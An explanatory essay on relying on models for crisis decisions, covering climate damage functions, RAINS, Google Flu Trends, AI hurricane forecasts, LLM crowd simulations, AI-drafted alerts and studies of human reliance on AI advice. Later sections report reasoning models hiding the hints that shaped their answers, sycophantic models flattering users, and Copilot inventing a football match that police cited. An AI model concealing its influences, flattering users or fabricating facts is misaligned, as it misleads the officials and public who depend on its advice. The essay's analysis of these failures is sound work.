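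Pindyck accepts that carbon should have a price, but he would rather ask experts directly how likely they think a catastrophe is, and pay to reduce that risk as a form of insurance. The experts would be guessing too, but nobody could mistake their guesses for calculated results. The two positions are closer than they seem. DICE can reasonably be used to test whether a conclusion holds when the damage function changes, but its damage figure of 8.5 per cent at 6°C is not reliable enough to use as an estimate of what would happen.

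### The Kotz estimate

Economists have tried to replace such assumptions with data. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They compared weather and economic growth in more than 1,600 regions over about forty years and concluded that past emissions and inertia had already committed the world to an income 19 per cent lower by about 2050 than it would have been without further climate change (likely range 11 to 29 per cent).

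The 19 per cent loss is relative to what incomes would otherwise have been, not to today's incomes. An economy growing by 2.5 per cent a year is about 85 per cent larger after 25 years, and with a 19 per cent loss it would still be 50 per cent larger than today. The estimate was still far above the DICE figures.

Much of the difference comes from how long the harm lasts. Suppose the weather cuts output by 1 per cent every year. If the economy recovers fully each time, output after 25 years is 1 per cent lower than it would have been. If it never recovers, output is 22 per cent lower. Kotz and colleagues found effects that persisted for several years, which put their estimate between these extremes. Small errors in estimating that persistence add up over decades.

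The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks and their supervisors use to look for financial risks. Less than seven months after the paper appeared, NGFS (2024) adopted the new damage function in Phase V, the fifth version of its long-term scenarios, and reported that projected losses had increased significantly. Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* puts the losses at 15 per cent of world output by 2050, with 2°C of warming, and 30 per cent by 2100, with 3°C. These figures are three times the network's earlier estimates and roughly fifteen times what DICE gives at the same temperatures.

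### The error and the retraction

Two critiques appeared in *Nature* in August 2025. One showed that the result depended heavily on one country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. Removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss in 2100 under a high-emissions future from 62 per cent of output to 23 per cent. Uzbekistan has a tiny share of the world economy, but the method relies on years in which weather and growth changed together, so a few huge false swings in growth can outweigh thousands of ordinary observations.

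The other critique was that Kotz and colleagues had understated their uncertainty by not allowing for the correlation between neighbouring regions, which share much of the same weather and the same national economy. If 1,600 regions moved together in groups of sixteen, they would provide only about as much information as 100 independent regions, and the true margin of error would be four times the one calculated by treating all 1,600 as independent.

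The authors corrected the data, changed their method and posted a new version. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) presented this as a normal part of scientific debate. In a notice on its website, the NGFS (2024) told users about the critiques and said that the revision had "limited impacts on results" but still needed peer review. "Limited impacts" was accurate for the new central estimate, which was about 17 per cent instead of 19, but users could easily have concluded that the problem was minor.

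*Nature* and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK (2025) told the news site Retraction Watch that the authors broadly agreed with the issues raised and that their changes were too substantial for a correction. The retraction notice gives a wider range for mid-century losses, from 6 to 31 per cent. The authors maintain that climate change does substantial economic harm that outweighs the cost of ambitious emissions cuts. They plan to resubmit the study. Their new central estimate depends partly on statistical adjustments they introduced after learning about the errors, which is a good reason to wait for the review before using it.

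On the same day, the NGFS (2025) told users to be aware of the retraction when interpreting and applying Phase V results, but it did not tell them to stop using the affected figures. It promised a new method for the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and said that a new independent scientific committee would advise on them. It also repeated that its scenarios are not forecasts and that banks remain responsible for their own risk management.

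The network could identify which results the retraction affected, and it listed them in a longer notice (NGFS, 2025). They include all the physical damage results from NiGEM, one of its economic models. The retraction does not affect the short-term scenarios or results that cover only the cost of moving to cleaner energy. Several well-known stress tests are also unaffected because they used earlier versions of the scenarios. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists the Bank of England and the European Central Bank as users of Phase II, and the Bank of Japan as a user of Phase IV.

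In November 2024, the NGFS knew that a single recent study had tripled its estimates, and it had published a list of the method's limitations, though it could not have known that *Nature* would retract the paper. It could have shown the new function beside an older one, so that banks could see how much of their projected losses depended on the choice of function. It could also have asked for the calculation to be repeated with each country left out in turn, a routine check that would have exposed the problem. Given what it knew, the NGFS relied too heavily on the new estimate by adopting it alone.

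### RAINS and the 1994 sulphur protocol

European governments had relied on a model with better reason thirty years earlier. Sulphur dioxide from power stations was drifting across borders and falling as acid rain, which killed fish in Scandinavian lakes and damaged forests. In 1985 a group of countries each agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. The equal percentage was simple, but a tonne of sulphur does much more harm in some places than in others, and costs more to remove in some countries.

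For the next agreement, negotiators used RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), a model that IIASA had developed during the 1980s. RAINS started from each country's energy use and pollution controls, which gave its emissions. It then calculated how much sulphur fell on each square of a map of Europe:

deposition in square i = a(i,1) × E(1) + a(i,2) × E(2) + … + background

E(1) is the first country's emissions, and a(i,1) is the share of them that lands in square i. A separate European monitoring programme worked out these shares from weather data and could compare calculated sulphur levels with measurements at stations across the continent.

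The model compared the deposition with each square's critical load, the most acid its soils and lakes could take without long-term damage. It then searched for the cheapest combination of national cuts that would meet a chosen target. Suppose removing a tonne of sulphur costs $500 in country A and $300 in country B, but 20 per cent of A's sulphur lands on the threatened lakes and only 5 per cent of B's. Keeping a tonne out of the lakes then costs $2,500 in A and $6,000 in B, so A should cut first even though removing each tonne costs more there.

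Negotiators could question nearly every step. Governments supplied or checked the figures for their own energy plans and emissions, and national research teams mapped the critical loads using a common method. Delegations could run RAINS on a personal computer, change the target or a country's energy plan, and see who would have to pay. They also had results from two similar models built by other groups.

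The model changed what the negotiators bargained over. It showed that parts of northern Europe would stay above their critical loads even if every country used the best available controls, so the negotiators worked from a target of closing 60 per cent of the gap between 1990 deposition and the critical load. If a grid square received 15 units and could tolerate 5, its target was 9. The protocol that countries signed in Oslo in 1994 replaced the equal percentage cut with a separate target for each country. Measured against 1980, Germany promised to cut its emissions by 83 per cent by 2000 and Spain by 35 per cent, while Portugal did not have to cut at all by then. Politics still decided part of the outcome, as when Britain agreed to an 80 per cent cut but got until 2010 to make it.

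This reliance was better founded mainly because RAINS could estimate what the negotiators needed to know, which was where a tonne of sulphur would land and what it would cost to remove. Both estimates could be checked within a few years, but a damage estimate for 2100 cannot. The people who had to pay also had a reason to look for mistakes in each other's figures. A bank that used the Phase V losses had no similar chance to dispute the growth figures for Uzbekistan before it received them.

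RAINS also had weaknesses. A government that supplied its own cost figures could exaggerate them to get an easier target, and the critical loads depended on judgements about how much damage to accept. Agreement among negotiators did not prove the numbers right. Sulphur emissions later fell further than the protocol required, partly because heavy industry collapsed in eastern Europe and power stations switched from coal to gas. The energy plans used in the model did not include all of these changes, but the error did little harm because lower emissions made the targets easier to meet. The negotiators also had years to learn how the model worked, which officials facing a new epidemic do not have.

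## What AI systems now do in crisis response

Unlike the negotiators who used RAINS, people who use a system trained on data can rarely question its steps, so they judge it mainly by how well its output has matched events. Google Flu Trends, an early example in public health, matched past events very closely and then made large errors twice.

### Google Flu Trends

American doctors report to the CDC what share of their patients have flu-like illness, but the figures take a week or two to appear. In 2008 Google began estimating the same share from what people typed into its search engine. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues explained the method in *Nature* in 2009. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and tested each one separately against several years of CDC figures. They then ranked the searches by fit, combined them from the top down and stopped at 45, where the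 combination fitted best. The finished model had only two numbers to calibrate, b₀ and b₁:

logit(P) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(Q)

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and Q is the share of searches that match any of the 45 queries. The logit of a share x is the natural logarithm of x ÷ (1 − x), and using it keeps the estimate between 0 and 100 per cent.

The model's weak point was the choice of searches. Among 50 million candidates, some followed the flu only because they also peaked in winter, as searches about high-school basketball did, and the team had to remove these. Even so, in a test on 2007–08 data that the team had held back, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 would be perfect.

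In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, began to spread at a time of year when flu is normally rare. Google's flu estimates, which were based on people's searches, were far too low for the first wave, and Google revised its list of searches that autumn. At the peak of the 2012–13 winter season, its estimate was about twice the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's figures was more accurate, even though those figures were two weeks old.

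Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had altered what people typed. Alarming news could have had a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 100,000 have flu. Each of them searches for it once, and so does one in 500 of the healthy people, which makes about 1,200 searches. If a frightening news report leads one in 50 healthy people to search instead, there will be about 3,000 searches, and a model calibrated on the old pattern will estimate two and a half times as many cases, although nobody else has fallen ill.

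The CDC's figures showed each error within weeks, but the overestimates continued for most of two years. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### Hurricane forecasts

Learned weather models have a much better record, and forecasters now use them routinely. Like physics-based models, they start from the current state of the atmosphere and predict a storm's path and wind speed. Human forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC), part of the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, compare several models and issue an official forecast every six hours, which local officials use to decide on evacuations. The centre first used AI-based models in live operations in the 2025 season, according to its annual *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

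After each season the centre compares every forecast with a careful reconstruction of where the storm went. It measures skill against a simple baseline that knows only the storm's current motion and how past storms behaved:

skill (per cent) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The official Atlantic forecasts for 2025 had a skill of 72 per cent two days ahead. If the baseline missed by 200 nautical miles, a forecast with that skill would miss by 56.

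One model, from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, did slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. It was also very strong in the eastern Pacific at two to five days. The National Hurricane Center's own figures show that the official forecast no longer quite surpassed every individual model on storm tracks, although Hogsett says that it surpasses any individual model in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

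The gap widened in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) cites preliminary figures up to 6 September in which DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30 per cent at five days. The figures combine Atlantic and Pacific storms but include no Atlantic hurricane, because the first of the season, Isaias, formed in October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that three days before Isaias reached Florida, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The European and American physics-based systems put landfall too far west and at least a day too late. The analysis came from HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leaving the centre.

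If one model really is 30 per cent more accurate at five days, forecasters who blend it with weaker ones may be giving it too little weight. They have one good reason to hold back, which is that the model's track can swing from one run to the next, and a county can't start an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then start again. The track swung this way before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, even though the model's average error for that storm was lower than the official forecast's. The centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for a steadier forecast, and its own records could show whether it gives up too much.

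Scoring also shows which questions a model is good at. In 2025 ECMWF's AI model did well on storm tracks but forecast wind speed worse than the simple baseline. A likely cause is the training data, which average the atmosphere over squares about 30 kilometres wide. A hurricane's most violent winds often blow in a narrower ring, so the averaging weakens them. DeepMind's model also learned from records of thousands of individual storms, and it has roughly matched the official wind forecasts in 2026. However, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that it did worse than the centre's blend on the strength of Isaias. In August ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the wind error to a third when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms. It covers the single forecast but not yet the sets of many runs that forecasters prefer, so Lowry still advised caution about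 those.

### Storms missing from the training data

Even a long run of good scores includes few of the worst events. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Qiang Sun and colleagues tested how FourCastNet, a learned weather model, handles storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained versions of it on data without cyclones of Category 3 or above, then had them forecast Category 5 storms. The models failed, predicting storms that were too weak. But when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there to some extent, apparently by using what it had learned from other oceans.

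The record of AI weather models on extreme events is partly reassuring. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in October 2025, was exceptional for Jamaica but not for the world, and NOAA rated DeepMind's track forecasts for it as equal to or slightly better than the official ones. Events with no precedent anywhere are harder to forecast. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several leading AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model did better, and the AI models fell further short the more an event exceeded the old record. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a good average score would not show whether they have.

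Flood forecasting depends on sparser records. Google says in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) that it forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead in about 150 countries, including places without river gauges, and urban flash floods up to a day ahead. Official alert agencies help it warn the public. For flash floods, Google used its language model Gemini to turn millions of public reports into a list of past floods. The reports are a proxy for floods, as searches were for flu. Where few people report on floods, a flood may be missing from the list only because nobody wrote about it, and the lack of reports would also make a missed warning harder to discover.

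### Epidemic forecasts

AI has had less success in epidemics so far. Digital Planet's *Why AI Failed to Live Up to Its Potential During the Pandemic*, from Tufts University, attributes the disappointing results during COVID-19 to poor datasets, bias and human error. The most promising newer work uses AI to write forecasting programs rather than to make forecasts directly.

American research groups send weekly forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions to a shared hub, which combines them into an ensemble. In 2025 a Google team tried to beat the ensemble with programs written by a language model, as Eser Aygün and colleagues describe in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. The model wrote a forecasting program, a computer scored it on past admissions, and the model revised it. They repeated this cycle many times, building on the programs that scored best.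 Some programs combined ideas from methods that research groups had already submitted. Fourteen of the programs scored better than the hub's ensemble.

The programs use past admissions to forecast a range for each of the coming weeks, so health departments could check the errors soon afterwards. Critics can also read the code, as they can with an older simulation. But the Google team ran its programs on a season that was already over, while the hub's ensemble had issued its forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. A search through many programs can also favour those that happen to suit the test period, as the search through 50 million phrases did. Forecasts submitted in real time through a change of variant or behaviour would be better evidence.

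### Simulating a graduation ceremony

Emergency planners have few events to learn from, and some have tried using language models to simulate people. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes sixteen months of work with a university's emergency team, mainly with five staff members who had not routinely used simulations before.

The first version of the simulation had 100 simulated students reacting to a lockdown announcement and messaging each other online. The planners cared about rumours but distrusted the simulation, because they had no way to compare it with real conversations, many of which take place in private groups. The researchers switched to simulating the evacuation of the graduation ceremony, which the planners could watch every year. A 500-person version left out the aisles, disabled people and the volunteers who direct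 the crowd. After the researchers added these and increased the number of people to 3,000, the planners began to use the simulation.

In the final version, OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 decided what each simulated person would do and say, given that person's role, companions and surroundings and the official announcement. Ordinary rules handled walking and collisions. The planners saw recordings of the crowd and comparisons between plans, but did not adjust the settings themselves. One planner noticed that the trouble began well inside the stadium, and that "by the time the crowd reaches the exits, it's too late." The team showed recordings to volunteers before the 2025 ceremony.

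At the ceremony, the researchers found that more than half of those present were relatives and friends, whom the simulation had left out. Students went looking for their families, and the worst crowding formed near the family seats. The researchers then added relatives to the simulation, bringing the total to about 13,000 people, and the planners agreed that the routine exit now looked right.

They then tested changes to the plan. Moving the volunteers barely affected the time it took for 80 per cent of people to leave, but opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut it by 23 per cent. The university sent the exit proposal for a feasibility review. It adopted two other proposals, to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones and to use different procedures for different emergencies.

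Li and colleagues call their comparison of the simulation with the 2025 ceremony validation, but it was closer to calibration, because they had redesigned the simulation after watching that ceremony. The 2026 ceremony would have been a better test, though even that could not show how people behave during a bomb threat. The researchers say that trust gained on routine events "bootstraps" trust in emergencies, where checking is difficult or impossible. That may help a useful tool get adopted, but it can also lead planners to rely on it too much, because the way a calm crowd behaves is little evidence of how a frightened crowd will behave.

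The planners' decisions were fairly safe, because extra training does little harm if the simulation is wrong, and engineers can examine the exit. The exit's advantage may come mostly from the shape of the stadium, in which case a conventional crowd model without language would have shown it too. The study did not include that comparison. It did find that fluent, lifelike behaviour was a liability in the early versions, because it made an incomplete simulation look relevant and hid its limits.

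### AI-written emergency alerts

Language models are also good at writing public warnings, which emergency managers often do badly. Snair, Miller and Erwin's *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* gives an invented example of an ammonia leak alert that tells people in the "ERZ" to start "SIP protocols", meaning that people in the danger zone should stay indoors.

A drafting tool writes an alert from the facts of the incident and a set of rules. Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI with emergency alerts and warnings* describes a trial in which researchers told a model to state who was sending the message, what the danger was, where and when it applied, and what people should do. Mobile alerts had to fit within 90 or 360 characters. A 90-character version of the ammonia alert might read "Ammonia leak north of Highway 54. Go indoors now and shut windows. Do not drive away."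 This is clear, but it leaves out the sender, the time and the eastern edge of the danger zone, and somebody who knows the area has to decide whether those omissions matter.

Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but that experts think its use is already widespread. After Isaias, a meteorologist told Laura Myers of the University of Alabama about a county emergency manager who had published a chatbot's graphic of dangerous winds on the Alabama coast. The graphic was wrong, and the error was discovered only because the meteorologist saw it. Texas Connect (2025) reports that University of Texas researchers found people often considered AI-written messages more credible than human ones. If so, good drafting will make correct warnings more effective, but it will also increase the danger from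 incorrect ones.

Other tools are at an earlier stage. Texas A&M Stories' *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes one that sorts weather, disaster and humanitarian reports so that emergency staff can find what they need. Its most serious mistakes would probably be omissions, which are hard to spot because staff can't know they needed a report they never saw.

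On 10 November 2026, ahead of the leaders' summit in Miami in December, the science academies of the G20 countries published recommendations on using advanced technology in disasters. *Managing natural disasters through international cooperation* (2026), from the German academy Leopoldina, says that technology should support people and not replace them. The academies also call for human oversight, local validation and continuous evaluation (Gibson, 2026, *G20 urged to look at advanced tech to strengthen disaster resilience*). Hurricane forecasting already comes close to this standard. An emergency manager who uses a chatbot against the rules provides some human oversight, but nobody evaluates the results. Allowing chatbots and logging every draft and correction may therefore be better than a ban that staff ignore.

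### How AI advisers differ from simulation models

Experts had to explain the numbers that older models produced, whereas a language model can generate an explanation with its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, tested how often such explanations reveal what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, added a hint towards one answer, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may behave differently. An official who writes "we are inclined to close the schools; what do you advise?" has also given a hint. The reply may list sound public-health reasons without mentioning that the official's preference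 changed the advice.

A simulation usually has a limited purpose. RAINS, for example, could not have written a press release. A general language model can simulate the public, draft an announcement and summarise the results for the person in charge, but success at one of these tasks is little evidence of success at the others. Using the same model for several tasks also creates correlated errors. If a planner tests an AI-written warning on simulated residents run by the same model, and the model misjudges how a phrase sounds to frightened people, the residents will probably misjudge it in the same way and the warning will pass. For the same reason, the responses of 13,000 simulated people who share one language model are not independent of one another.

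The record may also come from a version that is no longer in use. Meszaros reports that vendors can update AI models within weeks or months, while the owners of physics-based weather models usually update theirs once a year at most. Frequent updates are a large part of why the forecasts have improved so fast. But a hurricane season may bring only a dozen or so storms, and if an update comes halfway through, only about half of them can be used to judge the new version. Developers can run it on old storms, as ECMWF did with its wind correction, but they already know how those storms turned out. Similarly, if OpenAI withdraws GPT-4.1, the university planners will have to check the crowd again with its replacement.

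Speed can make advice better. Google says its cyclone model generates up to 1,000 possible outcomes for a storm, which gives forecasters a fuller picture of the risks than a few slow runs would. But speed can also leave people too little time to check the advice, a concern that applies to military systems such as Maven, which helps to select targets. A six-hour forecasting cycle leaves time to debate the advice, but a city 100 kilometres from an earthquake has roughly half a minute before the most damaging waves arrive.

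Google's earthquake system sends warnings without waiting for a person to approve them. Android phones detect the first, weaker waves, and Google's software estimates the location and magnitude within seconds. The system is narrow, but it does part of what an orchestrating agent would do. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey in February 2023, the software badly underestimated it. The BBC reported in July 2025 that about 10 million people could have received the most urgent warning, which overrides a phone's silent mode, but that only 469 such warnings went out. Google had earlier said that the system performed well. Its researchers later tested an improved version on data from the same earthquake and found that it would have sent the urgent warning to 10 million phones. The public learned the size of the failure more than two years after the disaster, from figures that only Google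 could have supplied.

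## When people follow AI advice that is wrong

Google sends earthquake alerts without anyone approving them, but most AI advice in a crisis still goes to a person who can reject it. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people use AI advice, including how often they accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

### Measuring reliance

In a typical experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Without the first answer, nobody could tell whether a person who agrees with the AI followed it or already held the same view. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In plainer terms, they are:

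uptake = the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer, when they started wrong and the AI was right

resistance = the share of cases in which people keep their own answer, when they started right and the AI was wrong

Suppose an official and an AI adviser each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The adviser is right 900 times and the official 800 times, and their errors are independent.

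| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official right | 720 | 80 |
| Official wrong | 180 | 20 |

If the official never drops an answer that the adviser shares, the number of right final decisions is

720 + 180 × uptake + 80 × resistance

An official who always follows the adviser has an uptake of 100 per cent and a resistance of zero, and makes 900 right decisions. One who catches half of the 80 errors and still accepts every useful correction makes 940. But people who challenge an adviser usually reject some good advice too. Rejecting 40 of the 180 useful corrections, or 22 per cent, would cancel the gain.

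The official can improve on the adviser's answers only by being right where the adviser is wrong. If the official were also wrong on all 100 questions the adviser got wrong, the 80 correctable errors would drop to zero, and the pair could not get more than 900 questions right, however careful the official was. The same problem arises when an official checks one AI model with another that makes similar mistakes.

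An official can be expected to reject wrong advice only if there is some sign that it is wrong, so seldom rejecting such advice does not by itself prove overreliance.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

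Two of the experiments show how much this depends on the task. The last column gives the calculated score for someone who always knew when to trust the AI, assuming the errors were independent.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

People were good at identifying birds and came close to the best possible result. They were barely better than chance at judging hotel reviews, and their changes made the AI's answers worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, officials who turn to an AI because they don't know the subject will also be worse at telling when to trust it.

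When the AI was better than the person, the two together scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone on the same scale. A person with the final say can only bring the score below the AI's own by rejecting right advice more often than they correct wrong advice. On average, then, these experiments show a good deal of underreliance, though people often cite such losses as a warning about blind trust.

Studies of generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself.

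Experiments have found that doctors sometimes follow wrong AI advice and sometimes ignore good advice. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave difficult cases to 50 American doctors. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those with only their usual references scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers wrote its prompt carefully, so some of the gap may come from how the doctors asked their questions rather than from ignoring good answers.

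Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong advice affected 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI. Half of them saw a language model's recommendations on six cases, and the other half saw recommendations with errors planted in three of the six. The second group scored 73 per cent and the first 85, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Some of that difference arose because the second group lacked good advice on three cases, so automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against other available evidence, probably accounts for less than 14 points.

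### Knowledge, hurry and high stakes

Knowing something about AI does not reliably protect people from following its wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The study compared different people, so it doesn't prove that a short training course would make an official too trusting. But it is a reason to test such courses before relying on them.

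*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how time pressure affects experts' use of AI advice. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI advice. Their estimates generally improved with the AI, although wrong advice overturned correct estimates at a reported rate of 7 per cent. With a time limit, their measured reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54. They did not abandon correct estimates more often, but these mistakes seemed to become more serious. More confident experts relied on the AI less.

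In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. People with more to lose gave in to wrong advice more often, though this was only a trend. If the trend holds outside the laboratory, officials may check an AI's advice less carefully when a mistake would do more harm.

### Advice that flatters

Language models often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering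 replies as better and trusted the model more.

These were private quarrels, not policy decisions, but the worked example shows why flattery would be a problem for an official. Suppose the official states a preferred answer, and the adviser switches to it in half of the cases where it would have disagreed. It gives up 90 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so it is now right 850 times instead of 900. But it agrees with the official 870 times instead of 740, so it appears more reliable to the official even though it is less accurate.

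Agreement may also make people less careful. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people looked less closely at an AI's reasoning when they shared its conclusion. As a simple precaution, officials can write down their own view first and leave it out of their question to the AI.

### Explanations, stated confidence and deciding first

Explanations may not help people spot bad advice, though many designers hoped they would. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased the uptake of right advice compared with explanations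 that listed the features behind it, but they lowered resistance to wrong advice by between 1 and 25 per cent compared with no explanation.

If AI advice is usually right, an explanation that makes all of it more persuasive, including the wrong advice, will raise people's average score. This may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from AI that explained itself. Their 2024 analysis had found that explanations had no significant effect on how people working with AI performed compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. Neither result shows that people had become better at catching errors.

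Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI's answer took much less work than solving the problem alone. A route drawn through a maze is easy to check, but a paragraph on why a town should evacuate is not, unless it points to gauge readings that the reader can look up. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, and people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. Sceptical people may be more likely to open the evidence, so this does not prove that evidence makes people sceptical.

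Stated confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis either, but it can help if the official does better than the adviser on the questions the adviser marks as doubtful. Suppose the adviser in the example marks 200 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, and 70 of its 100 errors are among them, so it is right on only 65 per cent of the doubtful questions. If the official is still right on 80 per cent of those, he or she should answer them alone and follow the adviser on the rest. Together they would get 160 + 770, or 930, right, which is 30 more than the adviser alone. If the official also gets only 65 per cent of the doubtful questions right, the gain disappears. Before adopting such a rule, an agency would need to check how often the adviser and the official are each right on the doubtful questions. It could not use the rule with an adviser that sounds equally sure of everything.

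Requiring people to decide before they see the advice reduces overreliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that such measures can also increase underreliance. In the example, raising resistance to bad corrections from 30 to 50 per cent saves 16 decisions, but a fall of only 9 points in the uptake of good corrections, which are more common, loses them again. The rule makes more sense where accepting a wrong answer would do far more harm than rejecting a right one. It also leaves a record of people's first answers, which an agency needs to measure its staff's reliance.

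Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than asking people to review everything. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, and the experiments differed in other ways, so agencies would have to test it on their own work.

### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English club Aston Villa played Israel's Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting supporters in the stadium. The city's Safety Advisory Group, a council-run panel that advises on event safety, had decided on 16 October that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets. It acted on a recommendation from West Midlands Police, whose case relied heavily on disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

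After public criticism of the ban, the panel met again on 24 October to reconsider it. The police told the panel in a written report that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

The government asked the police inspectorate to examine the advice, and the resulting *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists eight inaccuracies in the written report. A police interviewee told inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told MPs in December that the match came from "social media scraping". In January he told them that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January. According to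 the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence in January, although others in the force knew by then. Two days after his letter, the home secretary said she no longer had confidence in him (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief*, 2026).

The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later. Other AI output may have contributed. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. It found that a police letter of 10 October contained information from an AI search. Cooke found that officers did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the panel on 16 October, but that the commanders would have had those errors in mind when they made their recommendation.

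The evidence does not show that the AI was decisive. Police had reliable intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves, and they had spoken to Dutch officers directly. Several of the errors could have arisen without AI. For example, the report said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, but Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the advice, meaning that the police gave too much weight to material that fitted what they already believed about the fans. They would have done little to challenge a false claim that fitted those beliefs, whether or not they trusted the AI that produced it.

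The checks that should have caught the error did not work. Some of the material bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report. MPs concluded that the police had failed to do "even basic due diligence" and that the panel had not challenged them enough. The panel could not have discounted the AI's contribution, because the report presented it as police information.

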